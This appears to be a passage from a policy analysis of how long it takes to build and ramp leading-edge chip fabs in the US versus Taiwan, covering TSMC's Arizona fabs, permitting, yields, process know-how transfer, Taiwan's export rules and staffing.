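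The law exempting some fabs from environmental review mostly prevented a new delay. CSIS's *What Environmental Regulations Mean for Fab Construction* explains that NEPA had not usually been an obstacle to building fabs. It became a threat because the CHIPS Act brought federal money into private projects. Shepardson (2024), in *Biden exempts some semiconductor factories from environmental reviews*, also reported that subsidised projects could have faced additional reviews without the exemption. Fabs still needed air permits, and the law did little for companies that took no subsidy.

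A change to the air rules could save more time. In July 2025, TSMC asked the regulator in Maricopa County, Arizona, to let it build the core and shell of a fab before getting an air permit. That September, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA 2025) agreed that the county could interpret its rules to allow this. TSMC still could not install machines or lay their pipes and foundations without the permit. It would also bear the risk that the county would refuse the permit, leaving it with an empty shell.

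EPA's *Begin Actual Construction in the New Source Review (NSR) Preconstruction Permitting Program* (2026) proposed writing this approach into national rules. The change would let companies build structures that emit nothing, including some foundations, walls and roofs, while they wait for the permit. It was still a proposal in October 2026, according to National Law Review's *What’s New in New Source Review?* (2026). States that run their own permit programmes may have to amend their rules before builders there can benefit, according to National Law Review's *EPA Proposal Aims to Clarify Scope of Construction Activities*.

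Other changes are smaller or very recent. Guidance from July 2026 would let regulators in areas with poor air quality issue a permit before a company has secured the specific emission cuts that must offset its pollution, but the company could not operate the plant until it had secured them. On 2 December 2026, EPA (2026) announced a final rule on water quality certification under the Clean Water Act, which is too recent to have shortened any fab project.

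### A worked example

The example below uses the figures above to give a rough timetable. It assumes that Exyte's count ends at handover and that installation takes six months, in line with the difference between Exyte's and VerWey's figures. It allows the full year for qualification and ramp.

| Stage | Taiwan (months) | US (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Permits and design before construction | 6 | 14 |
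| Construction, up to handover | 13 | 24 |
| Installation of machines (assumed) | 6 | 6 |
| Qualification and ramp | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 37 | 56 |

If Exyte's figures already include installation, the totals fall to 31 months in Taiwan and 50 in the US. Either way, the US fab takes about one and a half times as long. The popular claim that it takes twice as long is true only of constructing the building.

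TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, gave a similar range on an earnings call in 2026. According to SemiWiki, he said that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up, or 36 to 60 months in total. He was answering a question about Elon Musk's plans to make chips, so he had some reason to stress the difficulty. Still, the one-year ramp in the last row of the table may be too short. A two-year ramp would raise the totals to 49 months in Taiwan and 68 in the US. Even with the shorter ramp, a US fab would take over a year and a half longer than the three-year minimum that Varas and colleagues gave for replacing Taiwan's foundries.

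Faster permits would close less than half of the gap. If American builders could start after six months, as they do in Taiwan, the US total would fall from 56 months to 48, removing eight of the 19 months, or 42%. That is a generous estimate of what permit reform could save before construction, because some of those eight months are spent on design. Quicker approvals might save a little more time during construction by reducing interruptions. Even if a US company could start building on the first day, it would need 42 months, five more than the whole process takes in Taiwan.

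Building the shell first could achieve much of this saving even if regulators worked no faster. If construction of the shell began in month six and the air permit arrived between months 12 and 18, the permit would probably come before much of the remaining work depended on it. A company planning several fabs on one site can also apply for the next fab's permit while building the current one. In January 2026, TSMC was applying for a permit for its fourth Arizona fab while its third was under construction, according to Focus Taiwan. Permit delays therefore matter most for the first fab on a new site.

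## What have TSMC's plants outside Taiwan shown?

TSMC has shown that it can copy a leading-edge fab abroad. Its first fab in Phoenix, Arizona, reached volume production in late 2024, about three and a half years after construction began and four and a half years after TSMC announced the fab. Those times are close to the 42 and 56 months in the worked example for a US fab. However, TSMC had already been using the same process in Taiwan for at least two years.

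### Arizona, fab by fab

TSMC announced the project in 2020 as a $12 billion investment and has enlarged it several times since. The table compares TSMC's earlier target dates with the project's status in December 2026.

| Fab | Process | Earlier targets for volume production | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | N4 and N5 | 2024, then 2025 | In volume production since the fourth quarter of 2024 |
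| 2 | N3 | 2026, then 2028, then the second half of 2027 | Machines going in, production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
| 3 | N2 and A16 | By the end of the decade | Under construction, no firmer date |
| 4 | N2 and A16 | None | Early construction |
| 5 | A14 or similar | None | Ground broken on 4 December 2026 |
| 6 | A14 or similar | None | Announced |

Fab 1 started slightly earlier than the US government expected. NIST's *TSMC Arizona*, a page on the company's CHIPS Act award, gave expected start dates of the first half of 2025 for fab 1, 2028 for fab 2 and the end of the decade for fab 3.

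The date for fab 2 has moved the most. In December 2022, TSMC promised 3-nanometre production in 2026, but by the time of the award this had slipped to 2028. C.C. Wei, the chairman, moved it up to the second half of 2027 in TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), citing strong customer demand. In October 2026, he narrowed it to the third quarter, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). Mickle found that TSMC had earlier lacked the orders to justify half of the complex. Arizona's dates therefore reflect how much TSMC wanted to build as well as how fast it could build.

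Reports conflict on when machines move into TSMC's second and third Arizona fabs. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026) said they would go into fab 3 during 2026, but in the transcript of the same call, Wei was talking about fab 2. TrendForce, citing Nikkei, expected machines to move into fab 2 between July and September 2026. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, gave the fourth quarter for fab 2 and September 2027 for fab 3. On 15 October 2026, Wei said that machines were being moved into fab 2 and installed, according to UDN's *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期*. Most likely, fab 2 began receiving machines around the start of October 2026, and fab 3 will probably not receive them until autumn 2027.

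TSMC broke ground on fab 3 in spring 2025 (Evertiq, *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab*, 2025). That October, according to SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment*, Wei told investors that the company was preparing to bring 2-nanometre production to Arizona sooner than planned. He gave no new date. *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (周, 2026), an article in a Taiwanese investment weekly, estimated that fab 3 could contribute from 2028 at the earliest, which is plausible if the machines arrive in September 2027.

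Fab 4 is at an earlier stage. TSMC confirmed in April 2026 that it had started initial construction of the fab and of its first Arizona packaging plant, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *TSMC starts construction its 1.6nm and 2nm-capable U.S. fab* reports that fabs 3 and 4 are meant for 2-nanometre-class processes, and fabs 5 and 6 for A14 or related ones.

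At the groundbreaking for fab 5, President Trump said the plant would make the world's first 1.4-nanometre chips. TSMC listed A14, its 1.4-nanometre process, only among those it plans for the whole site, and gave no date, according to People News' *台積電赴美新局》川普喊3650億美元、首批1.4奈米美製 台積電揭真實布局*. If fab 5 takes as long as fab 1 did, it will reach volume production around mid-2030, two years after TSMC expects to start making A14 chips.

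### The $265 billion plan

The plan grew from $12 billion to $65 billion for three fabs, then to $165 billion in March 2025 and $265 billion in July 2026. Trump put the total at $365 billion in his speech at the groundbreaking, but People News reported that TSMC told reporters afterwards it was still $265 billion. The extra $100 billion was probably July's increase counted twice.

Official counts of the plants differ too. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) gives 12 facilities, counting fabs and packaging plants together. Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026) gives ten fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre. TSMC lists six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre, and says it intends to build "several more"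 fabs as well as packaging plants.

Wei's answer to an analyst in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) explains most of the difference. He expected "four or more" additional plants and agreed that this number included packaging. The eight plants in the earlier plan and four new ones add up to the Commerce Department's 12. Arizona's count of ten fabs assumes that all four new plants will make wafers, but TSMC has said it intends to build more packaging plants. If the company builds exactly four new plants, the site will have at most nine wafer fabs.

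Wei said that TSMC had a plan for the new $100 billion but no firm schedule, because the pace would depend on the market and customers. The $165 billion plan already ran beyond 2030, according to Phoenix Business Journal. The $265 billion is therefore a statement of intent, and only fab 1 has produced chips in volume so far.

### What held up the first fab

Most of Fab 1's delay came after its first machines arrived. TSMC started construction in April 2021. In December 2022, it held an event with President Biden to mark the arrival of the first equipment (The Korea Times, *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push*, 2026). Those 20 months are shorter than Exyte's figure of 24 months for constructing a US fab, although the ceremony doesn't prove that the whole cleanroom was ready. Volume production began about two years later.

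Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told investors in July 2023 that the company could not find enough workers skilled in installing fab equipment. He moved the start of production from 2024 to 2025. TSMC then made up some of the lost time and started volume production in the last quarter of 2024, still within the year it had originally promised.

Fab 2 should complete the same stage much faster. If its machines began arriving around the start of October 2026 and volume production starts in the third quarter of 2027, the stage will have taken nine to twelve months, compared with two years at fab 1. If TSMC meets that schedule, the improvement would be good evidence that its American workforce and contractors have learned from fab 1.

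Faster construction is harder to confirm. Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026), a German report based on Taiwan's Commercial Times, says TSMC has cut the time to build a fab abroad from about six quarters to four or five. Hartware attributes this to experience with local supply chains, regulation and project management. The figure doesn't come from TSMC, and Hartware doesn't explain which stages it covers. It can't cover a whole project, because the same article gives up to three years for building fab 1.

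Fab 3 does not fit the claim either. TSMC broke ground in late April 2025 and expects machines to arrive in September 2027, which is 29 months, or nearly ten quarters, later. The four or five quarters may refer to a shorter stage, such as fitting out a finished shell.

If TSMC starts installing machines in fab 3 on that date and reaches volume production nine to twelve months later, as it should at fab 2, fab 3 will have taken 38–41 months from groundbreaking to volume production. Fab 1 took 42–44 months from the start of construction. TSMC would have saved about a year on installation and qualification, but lost most of that time because the building took longer. It may have had no reason to finish the building sooner, since orders and machine deliveries also affect the schedule.

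Fab 2 is a poor guide to the total time a fab takes. TSMC had started building it by December 2022, so it will have taken more than four and a half years. But Wei said in January 2026 that construction was already complete, and the machines didn't arrive until the autumn. TSMC probably spent some of that gap fitting out the cleanroom, and some of the earlier delay waiting for customers.

### Is the node lag shrinking?

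The node lag is the time between volume production of a node in Taiwan and volume production of the same node abroad. For Arizona, it has not yet shrunk:

| Node | Volume production in Taiwan | Volume production in Arizona | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | Second quarter of 2020 | Fourth quarter of 2024 | 4.5 years |
| N4 | About 2022 | Fourth quarter of 2024 | 2–3 years |
| N3 | Fourth quarter of 2022 | Third quarter of 2027 (planned) | 4.75 years |
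| N2 | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Mid-2028 at the earliest, end of the decade at the latest | 2.5–5 years |

The N4 figure understates Arizona's lag behind Taiwan, because N4 is an improved version of N5 rather than a full generation, and fab 1 can make both. For full generations, the lag was 4.5 years for N5 and will be slightly longer for N3.

N2 could bring the first real reduction in Arizona's lag behind Taiwan. The lag will be about three years if fab 3 starts volume production in the second half of 2028, but four or five years, which is no improvement, if production starts only at the end of the decade. TSMC has officially committed only to the later date.

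TSMC's chip production in Arizona stays one generation behind Taiwan. Taiwan's newest node was N3 when Arizona began making N4 chips, and it will be N2 when Arizona begins making N3. By the time Arizona makes N2 chips, Taiwan will probably have moved on to A14.

TSMC has technical and legal reasons for this order. In the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said TSMC prioritises land in Taiwan for its newest node because production has to work closely with research and development. According to Tom's Hardware, TSMC will gain the legal right to make its later 2-nanometre processes and A16 in the US once it starts A14 production in Taiwan, which should happen by late 2028.

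Together these limits set a minimum lag. TSMC started N3 in late 2022 and N2 in late 2025, and plans to start A14 in 2028, so a new generation arrives roughly every three years. A foreign fab that is always one generation behind will therefore lag by about three years, even if TSMC builds it on time. Fab 3 could reach that minimum in 2028. After that, faster construction would not shorten Arizona's lag unless the company and the government changed their policies.

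### Kumamoto and Dresden

TSMC's other new foreign plants help separate the effect of the country from that of the process. Its first fab in Kumamoto, Japan, makes chips at 12 to 28 nanometres, including image sensors. The fab in Dresden, Germany, will use similar processes to make chips for cars and industry. Both fabs are joint ventures with local companies, and their processes are much older and simpler than N4.

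| Plant | Process | Construction began | Volume production | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona fab 1 | N4 and N5 | April 2021 | Fourth quarter of 2024 | 42–44 months |
| Kumamoto fab 1 | 12–28 nanometres | April 2022 | Late 2024 | About 32 months |
| Dresden | 12–28 nanometres | August 2024 | End of 2027 (original target) | About 40 months |

Kumamoto started building a year after Arizona and reached volume production at about the same time. Kumamoto's simpler process probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because TSMC allowed about eight months more for Dresden than for Kumamoto, though the two use much the same processes. Dresden's timetable is much closer to Arizona's, even though Arizona's process is far more difficult.

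The time it takes to build a fab and start production therefore seems to depend more on the country than on the process. This agrees with VerWey's data, in which Japan was the fastest place to build, and with Exyte's equal construction times for Europe and the US. The evidence is still thin, because the plants differ in size and Dresden has yet to start production. TSMC also set its pace partly by the market. In January 2026, Wei said construction in Dresden was going to plan but would not commit to a date, saying that the ramp would depend on customers' needs.

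Kumamoto's second fab will allow a better comparison, because TSMC will then have N3 fabs in both Japan and the US. TSMC had planned older processes for it, down to 6 nanometres, but switched to N3 in early 2026. Evertiq's *TSMC targets 3nm production at second Japan fab by 2028* (2026), citing a Taiwanese government filing, reports that TSMC plans to install the machines and start mass production there in 2028, with a capacity of 15,000 wafers a month.

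Fast construction in Japan has not led to newer chips there. Kumamoto will make N3 in 2028, more than five years after Taiwan, which is a longer lag than Arizona's. The lag depends at least as much on where TSMC chooses to make each node as on how fast local builders work.

### Do Arizona's yields match Taiwan's?

TSMC claims that its yields in Arizona at least match those in Taiwan. Rick Cassidy, then head of its US business, told a webinar in October 2024 that early yields in Arizona were about four percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan. Wei was more cautious in January 2025, telling investors that the yield of N4 production in Arizona was comparable to that of TSMC's fabs in Taiwan.

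Nobody outside TSMC appears to have published a check of the yield figures. Foundries rarely disclose yields, and a four-point difference means little unless we know which types of chip were compared and over what period. Both men also had reason to present the plant favourably, because customers and the US government had doubted that it would work.

The best outside evidence comes from customers. At the December 2026 groundbreaking, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said her company had already shipped millions of top-end server processors made in Arizona. Apple's Tim Cook expected the site to make more than 100 million advanced chips for Apple products in 2026, according to UA.News' *TSMC розпочала п’яту фазу чипового кампусу в Аризоні за $265 млрд*, which relayed a CNBC report. Apple and AMD test their own chips, so they know how many work and would be unlikely to order so many if yields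 were very poor.

However, neither large orders nor profits prove parity. Customers short of chips may accept a lower yield, especially if they also want a US source. Chen reported in July 2026 that fab 1 was contributing to TSMC's profits, but a fab can make money with mediocre yields when prices are high.

The claim is still believable, partly because Arizona starts each process later than Taiwan does. By the time Arizona started N4 production, engineers in Taiwan had spent years finding and fixing the causes of defects in that process and in N5 before it. N3 will be even more mature when fab 2 opens. If fab 3 starts in 2028, equal yields will be harder to achieve there, because engineers in Taiwan will have had less than three years of volume production in which to improve N2.

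### What the plants still take from Taiwan

TSMC already knew how to run all of these fabs. It developed N4 in Taiwan before it installed the first machine in Phoenix. Wei said in July 2026 that it now takes five to seven years to develop a new technology such as A14, build the capacity and ramp it up. Arizona skipped the development step. A newcomer without access to TSMC's processes would have to develop its own or license one from another company, so the 42–44 months for fab 1 don't show how long other companies would take.

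TSMC describes its future Arizona site as an "independent" cluster. Wei seems to have meant that it would be large enough to serve American customers by itself, since he was talking about scale rather than research. The plan includes a research centre, but TSMC hasn't said it will develop whole new nodes there.

TSMC also wants to keep control of any new fab. It is considering a site in Texas and has discussed using part of Terafab, the chip complex Elon Musk is planning. Wei insists that TSMC run any fab it takes part in, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026), but Musk intends Terafab to operate its own facilities. The companies had not reached a deal by October, and TSMC has shown no sign of sharing its methods with an outside operator.

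Nobody has tested whether the Arizona fabs could run without Taiwan. Fab 1 could probably keep making N4 chips for some time, because its machines are in place and the settings already work. But Fab 2's engineers still have to get N3 working. If they lost contact with the people who developed the process and have run it since 2022, they would have to solve many of the remaining problems themselves.

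## How quickly can the process know-how be moved?

TSMC can probably bring a process that already works in Taiwan to similar yields in a new fab within one or two years of installing the machines. A company that had to develop its own leading-edge process would need several more years, even with identical machines. It would lack process know-how, and the main effect would be low yield.

### Why a finished fab may make few good chips

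A speck of dust or a slightly uneven film can ruin a chip. Engineers count these faults as defects per square centimetre of wafer. If the defects fall at random, the simplest model of yield is

Y = exp(−A × D)

where Y is the yield, A is the area of the chip and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. A × D is the average number of defects on a chip, and the formula gives the chance that a chip has none. Yield therefore depends heavily on the size of the chip:

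| Chip | Yield at 0.1 defects per cm² | Yield at 0.5 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|
| Small chip, 1 cm² | 90% | 61% |
| AI processor, 8 cm² | 45% | 2% |

A 300-millimetre wafer has room for at most 88 of the larger chips. About 40 of them would work at the lower defect density, but only one or two at the higher, although the wafer would cost about as much to make. A new fab could therefore sell small chips well before it could make AI processors at an acceptable cost. Halving the defect density from 0.5 to 0.25 per square centimetre would raise the AI processor's yield from 2% to 14%, and a second halving would raise it to 37%.

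Fabs use refined versions of this model. Defects tend to cluster, which leaves more chips untouched than the formula predicts, and designers often add spare circuits so that a chip with a defect can still work. The simple model probably overstates the losses on AI processors, but defects do ruin a larger share of large chips than of small ones.

Defect density depends not only on the machines but also on settings, pipework, cleaning and maintenance, some of which engineers find hard to measure. Irwin and Klenow (1994) reported in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* that as much as 90% of output can fail early in a chip's production, compared with under 10% once the maker has experience.

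### Copying a process that already works

Engineers who copy a mature process know that the recipe works, because another fab is using it. If the new fab's yield is lower, something there must be different, and they can look for it. Engineers who develop a new process have no working version to compare with.

Copying a process can go badly even within one company. In the 1980s, Intel's factory performance dropped each time the company moved a new technology into manufacturing. Staff called this the "Intel U", after the shape of the yield curve. Intel (1998) described the problem and its remedy in the company's technology journal. At the 1-micron generation, the second and third factories changed the process to suit their existing equipment and habits, and task forces spent several months helping them catch up. At the 0.8-micron generation, the factories took about a year to reach equal yields.

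Intel's remedy was a form of matched-site transfer called "Copy Exactly". Chris McDonald, an Intel manager, wrote that engineers had to copy everything that might affect the process, unless copying was physically impossible or a change had an overwhelming competitive benefit. In a talk transcribed in STVP's *Copy Exactly* (2024), an Intel executive recalled that even the paint and tiles were the same. Many engineers disliked the policy because they wanted to tune their own machines. When the 21 people at one meeting asked for a vote, the executive told them that his vote would outweigh all of theirs.

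Intel's engineers compared the new line with the original at four levels:

1. They matched the physical inputs, such as gas flows, temperatures and pressures, down to the number of bends in a pipe.
2. They measured the result of each step, such as the thickness of a film.
3. They checked small test structures that several steps had produced together.
4. They compared the finished chips.

If the production lines differed at one level, the engineers had to find the cause, often at the level before. They were not allowed to compensate by adjusting another setting, because that might upset something nobody was measuring. In one case, tiny metal lines on the chips had a subtle fault. The engineers checked the few known differences between the sites and found within a week that someone had mistyped a setting. McDonald thought this would have taken many weeks under the old approach.

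He wrote that by the 0.25-micron generation, new Intel factories routinely matched the original line's yield from their first test wafers. This is a company's account of its own success, and the processes were simpler than today's. A typical process then had 300–500 steps, according to the same journal issue, whereas the most advanced chips now need more than 1,000. But the reasoning still applies. With more steps, engineers have more to copy and gain more from having a working line to compare with.

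Copying in this way requires the mother fab, the plant that already runs the process, to keep running it, share its data and documents, and lend engineers to inspect both sites. Intel's mother fab could not freely improve its own process, because each change had to go into all the lines within a week or on an agreed schedule.

TSMC's first Arizona fab had mother fabs in Taiwan, and the company claims its yields are comparable to those in Taiwan. TSMC's other fabs abroad can probably achieve similar results as long as its engineers in Taiwan can help.

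### What economists have measured

Economists call the fall in costs that comes with production experience "learning by doing". They usually express it as a learning rate, the percentage by which unit cost falls each time a firm's total past output doubles. Irwin and Klenow estimated the rate for memory chips, and *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) estimated it for chips made by foundries. The figures below from Goldberg and colleagues come from the paper's February 2026 revision.

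| | Irwin and Klenow | Goldberg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Seven generations of memory | Foundry chips, excluding memory |
| Period | 1974–92 | 2004–19 |
| Data | Quarterly shipments by 32 firms, and market prices | 17,089 survey responses from buyers of wafers |
| Learning rate | 20% on average | 22% |
| Value of a firm's own output compared with the same amount made by others | About 3 times | About 7 times, for output in other countries |
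| Learning from one chip generation to another | Weak | Substantial |

Both teams inferred production costs from chip prices because they couldn't observe the costs directly. They used a model in which firms choose how much to produce, knowing that producing more now will lower their later costs. They then estimated how much a firm's costs fell as it gained experience and as other firms did.

The newer estimate depends heavily on what counts as experience. When Goldberg and colleagues counted only a country's own output of one technology, the learning rate was 4%. It rose to 12% when they added the country's output of other technologies, and to 22% when they added foreign output. Countries that entered late started with lower prices than the leaders had, and their prices then fell more slowly. Chinese 90-nanometre wafers, for example, first sold for well below Taiwanese and Japanese prices.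 Goldberg and colleagues interpret these low starting prices as a sign that latecomers had learned from the leaders.

Early subsidies could also explain low starting prices. Goldberg and colleagues could not rule this out for China, but they saw the same pattern in every country that followed the leaders. Their data stop in 2019, before 3-nanometre production began. Wafer prices may also miss part of the learning, because buyers often gain when yield rises above the contract minimum. The rate of about 20% is fairly believable because two different datasets support it, but the size of the spillovers is much less certain.

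### What this means for a newcomer

The estimates by Goldberg and colleagues give a rough idea of the disadvantage. In their model, each doubling of experience cuts cost by about 22% (an exponent of −0.36). Experience is a producer's own past output of a technology, plus 14% of what other countries have made and 18% of its own output of other technologies.

Suppose TSMC has made a million wafers at a node, and a foreign newcomer has made 100,000. Leaving out older nodes, where TSMC also has far more experience than most rivals, the costs compare as follows:

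| Producer | Cost per wafer compared with TSMC in Taiwan |
|---|---|
| TSMC branch, if all the know-how transfers | The same |
| Newcomer that learns from others at the estimated rate | About 70% higher |
| Newcomer that learns nothing from others | About 130% higher |

The first row is an assumption, since neither study tested it. Irwin and Klenow had no data on separate plants, and Goldberg and colleagues knew only the country where a foundry was, so they would have counted Arizona's wafers as American experience. Irwin and Klenow quoted IBM engineers who said the company's plants in Germany and Vermont shared yield improvements immediately, but they also cited a study of Japanese firms that found learning transferred only partly between plants. Intel's experience suggests that how much learning transfers depends on how closely a company matches its sites.

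Learning rates are measured per doubling of total output, so they don't translate directly into years. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks* uses 20,000 wafers a month as a typical size for one 2-nanometre fab module. At that rate, a newcomer would reach 100,000 wafers in five months, 200,000 in 10, 400,000 in 20 and 800,000 in 40. The early gains would come quickly if customers placed enough orders, but few want wafers from a fab whose staff are still learning the process.

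*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, an earlier academic paper, argues that yields improve because firms work deliberately to raise them, not simply because they make more wafers. It also found that some knowledge is specific to the place where engineers developed the process, and that firms lose this knowledge when they move the process. Copy Exactly reduces the loss by making the new site as similar as possible to the original.

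Goldberg and colleagues suggest that knowledge may spread between chipmakers through machine makers such as ASML, through customers that use several foundries, and through licences or recruitment, but they could not tell which channel matters most. Firms can close some of these channels, so a newcomer's access is not guaranteed. They found no country outside the US that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. In a commentary on the Arizona plant, Goldberg (2024) used the same argument to explain why industrial policy had succeeded in Taiwan and South Korea but not in China.

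### Why matching Taiwan's newest node needs research abroad

A fab that only copies a process has to wait until most of the development work is done. Engineers try new materials and sequences on a development line, and many of these attempts fail. McDonald warned against using Copy Exactly at this stage because engineers need the freedom to change the process.

New factories can start using a process soon after the development line does. Intel made this possible by coordinating changes between its development line and the new factories before the transfer. TSMC could, in principle, do the same between Taiwan and Arizona. However, production teams have to work closely with researchers on a new node, as Wei explained, so TSMC would probably need a large development team in each place to launch a node in both at once.

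Research abroad would matter even more if contact with Taiwan ended, because fabs that copy Taiwan's processes would have no next node to copy. A new research organisation would probably take longer to develop one than the five to seven years that Wei gave for TSMC's experienced teams.

### Taiwan's rules on exporting new processes

Taiwan's government also wants to limit how soon TSMC takes a new process abroad. The main law is Article 22 of the Statute for Industrial Innovation, which legislators amended in April 2025. According to the Taipei Times, the old version required approval for overseas investments of more than NT$1.5 billion (about $46 million). Under the new one, companies investing in certain countries, industries or technologies also need approval if the investment could harm national security or economic development.

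Taiwan's government limits which chip generations TSMC can use abroad. Officials define the limits relative to "N", TSMC's newest process in Taiwan. In April 2025, Premier Cho Jung-tai confirmed an "N-1" policy, which let TSMC use a process abroad if it was one generation older, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan's government strengthens 'silicon shield'*. Officials later described a stricter "N-2" rule, which requires a gap of two generations. Lin Fa-cheng, a deputy minister at Taiwan's science council, told legislators that the government also keeps a list of critical technologies, reviews it every year and controls the staff who handle those technologies, according to Taiwan News.

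What counts as a generation makes a large difference. TSMC expects to start A16, an improved member of the 2-nanometre family, in 2027 and A14, the next full generation, in 2028. If the node after A14 follows about three years later, the earliest dates for making N2 abroad are:

| Rule | If A16 counts as a generation | If only full generations count |
|---|---|---|
| N-1 | 2027 | 2028 |
| N-2 | 2028 | About 2031 |

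The strictest version would keep N3 out of Arizona until A14 starts in Taiwan in 2028, but TSMC expects to make N3 in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027. Officials therefore probably count A16 as a generation or intend to allow exceptions. The example in Taiwan News is no clearer. In it, 1.6-nanometre technology becomes eligible for export once TSMC makes 1.2- or 1.4-nanometre chips in Taiwan, but 1.6 is only one step behind 1.4.

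The rule's legal status is also uncertain. Chambers' *Investing In... 2026* (2026), a guide for investors, says that most of the amended statute took effect on 7 May 2025, but that the cabinet would set a separate date for Article 22. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware wrote only that Taiwan had "debated" limits on TSMC's overseas fabs. It is safest to treat N-2 as a stated policy that a government could tighten or relax.

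Taiwan has separate export controls on strategic high-tech goods. Law.asia's *Taiwan blends semiconductor innovation and regulation to stay ahead* gives the maximum fine as NT$3 million, or less than $100,000, which would matter little to TSMC. But the authorities can also suspend a company's trading rights for up to a year or revoke its registration, and either would be very serious for an exporter.

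So far, the N-2 rule has probably delayed Arizona very little. TSMC already planned to bring N2 there in 2028 at the earliest, which the looser version of the rule would allow. The rule would matter more if TSMC wanted to launch a node in Taiwan and Arizona at the same time, because even N-1 forbids that. It doesn't apply to Intel, which develops its own processes.

### What the Arizona research centre might do

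TSMC announced a research centre for Arizona in March 2025. At the time, a spokeswoman said the company had not announced the timing, locations or technologies of its new investments, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC expands investments in the U.S. to $165 billion with new fabs*. The centre was still part of the plan in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC Arizona expansion on Friday*, but its purpose remains unclear.

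The centre could help Arizona's engineers improve processes already running there. The site would then depend less on Taiwan to solve everyday problems, and this work would fit within Taiwan's rules. The centre would not shorten the node lag, because each new process would still come from Taiwan.

Developing new nodes in Arizona would be a much larger undertaking. The centre would need its own development line with the newest machines and many researchers who now work in Taiwan. Taiwan's controls are also meant to keep these researchers' knowledge of unreleased processes at home. About 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometres and beyond will be in Arizona once the planned fabs are complete, according to Plant Services' *TSMC to invest $100 billion to expand semiconductor manufacturing facilities in Arizona*. However, TSMC could reach that share without developing any processes there.

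## Where would the workers come from?

A chipmaker can recruit most of a new fab's staff locally and train many of them in two years or less. The hardest people to find are the experienced staff who get a new line working, and TSMC's are mostly in Taiwan. The company could spare about a thousand of them for its first Arizona fab, but it would struggle to do the same for ten fabs at once.

### Who builds and runs a fab

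Electricians, pipefitters and welders build the fab, and most of them leave when it is finished. Field engineers from ASML and other equipment makers install the machines and return to service them. Technicians maintain the machines and the supply of gases and chemicals. Process and equipment engineers adjust the machines' settings and look for the causes of defects.

| Group | Usual training | Number for one fab |
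|---|---|---|
| Construction trades | 4–5 years for a full apprenticeship | About 8,500, if building takes two years |
| Technicians | 6–24 months | About 1,000 |
| Process and equipment engineers | 4–10 years of higher education, then experience | At least 400 |
| Machine makers' field engineers | A technical qualification, then training on one type of machine | No reliable public figure |

The construction figure is based on the hours of labour needed to build a large fab. The figures for technicians and engineers are based on TSMC's forecast of 6,000 staff for its first three Arizona fabs, or 2,000 each. These are divided using the mix that the consultancy Oxford Economics assumed for US chip manufacturing in the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Chipping Away* (2023): 50% technicians, 20% engineers, and the rest computer scientists and support staff. A leading-edge fab probably needs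 more engineers than that. TSMC's totals don't include field engineers, because they work for the machine makers.

Later plants may need fewer people each. Rose Castanares, the president of TSMC Arizona, expected the whole $165 billion plan to create 12,000 direct jobs, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s $165B Arizona Investment to Create 12,000 Jobs* (2025). The plan includes six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre, so that is an average of about 1,300 jobs per facility.

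The Phoenix site had more than 12,000 construction workers in November 2026, according to White House figures in The Korea Times' *Trump heads to Arizona next week for high-stakes expansion* (2026). Republic World's *Trump to Break Ground on TSMC's Arizona Expansion* gives a forecast of 40,000 different workers over the next four years. That forecast counts each person once, however short their stay, so the site would never need all 40,000 at the same time. It may also be out of date, because Arizona's governor was already using the same number in March 2025, according to Fortune (2025), before TSMC added the latest $100 billion.

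TSMC trains technicians in two ways, according to World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper in the US. Apprentices earn a salary while they train, which takes 12–18 months to maintain the building's systems and 18–24 months to work on machines or the manufacturing process. In 2026, local universities also started courses of 5–18 weeks that lead to a job interview. One 11-week course accepts people with no degree or chipmaking experience.

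Training someone to lead a team takes longer than training a technician. Mark Toro joined TSMC as a technician in 2022, aged 19, after a ten-day introductory course. By May 2025, he was a backup lead technician and expected to become a team leader when his manager returned to Taiwan, according to Axios' *Meet the Arizonans working at TSMC* (2025).

### How TSMC staffed Arizona

TSMC hired its first group of 250 Americans in April 2021, the month construction began (Greater Phoenix Economic Council, *TSMC hires first recruiting class of 250 employees*, 2021). It sent some early recruits to learn in its Taiwanese fabs, and one stayed for over a year (Axios, *Inside TSMC's cultural shift in Arizona*, 2025).

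TSMC then sent experienced staff from Taiwan to Phoenix. Shilov reported in *50% of TSMC's Arizona employees are from Taiwan, despite recent controversies* that about half of the company's 2,200 Arizona employees at the time had come from Taiwan. In May 2025, Axios put the total at 3,000 and said that more than half were American hires. Most of the others were Taiwanese on temporary assignments to train new employees.

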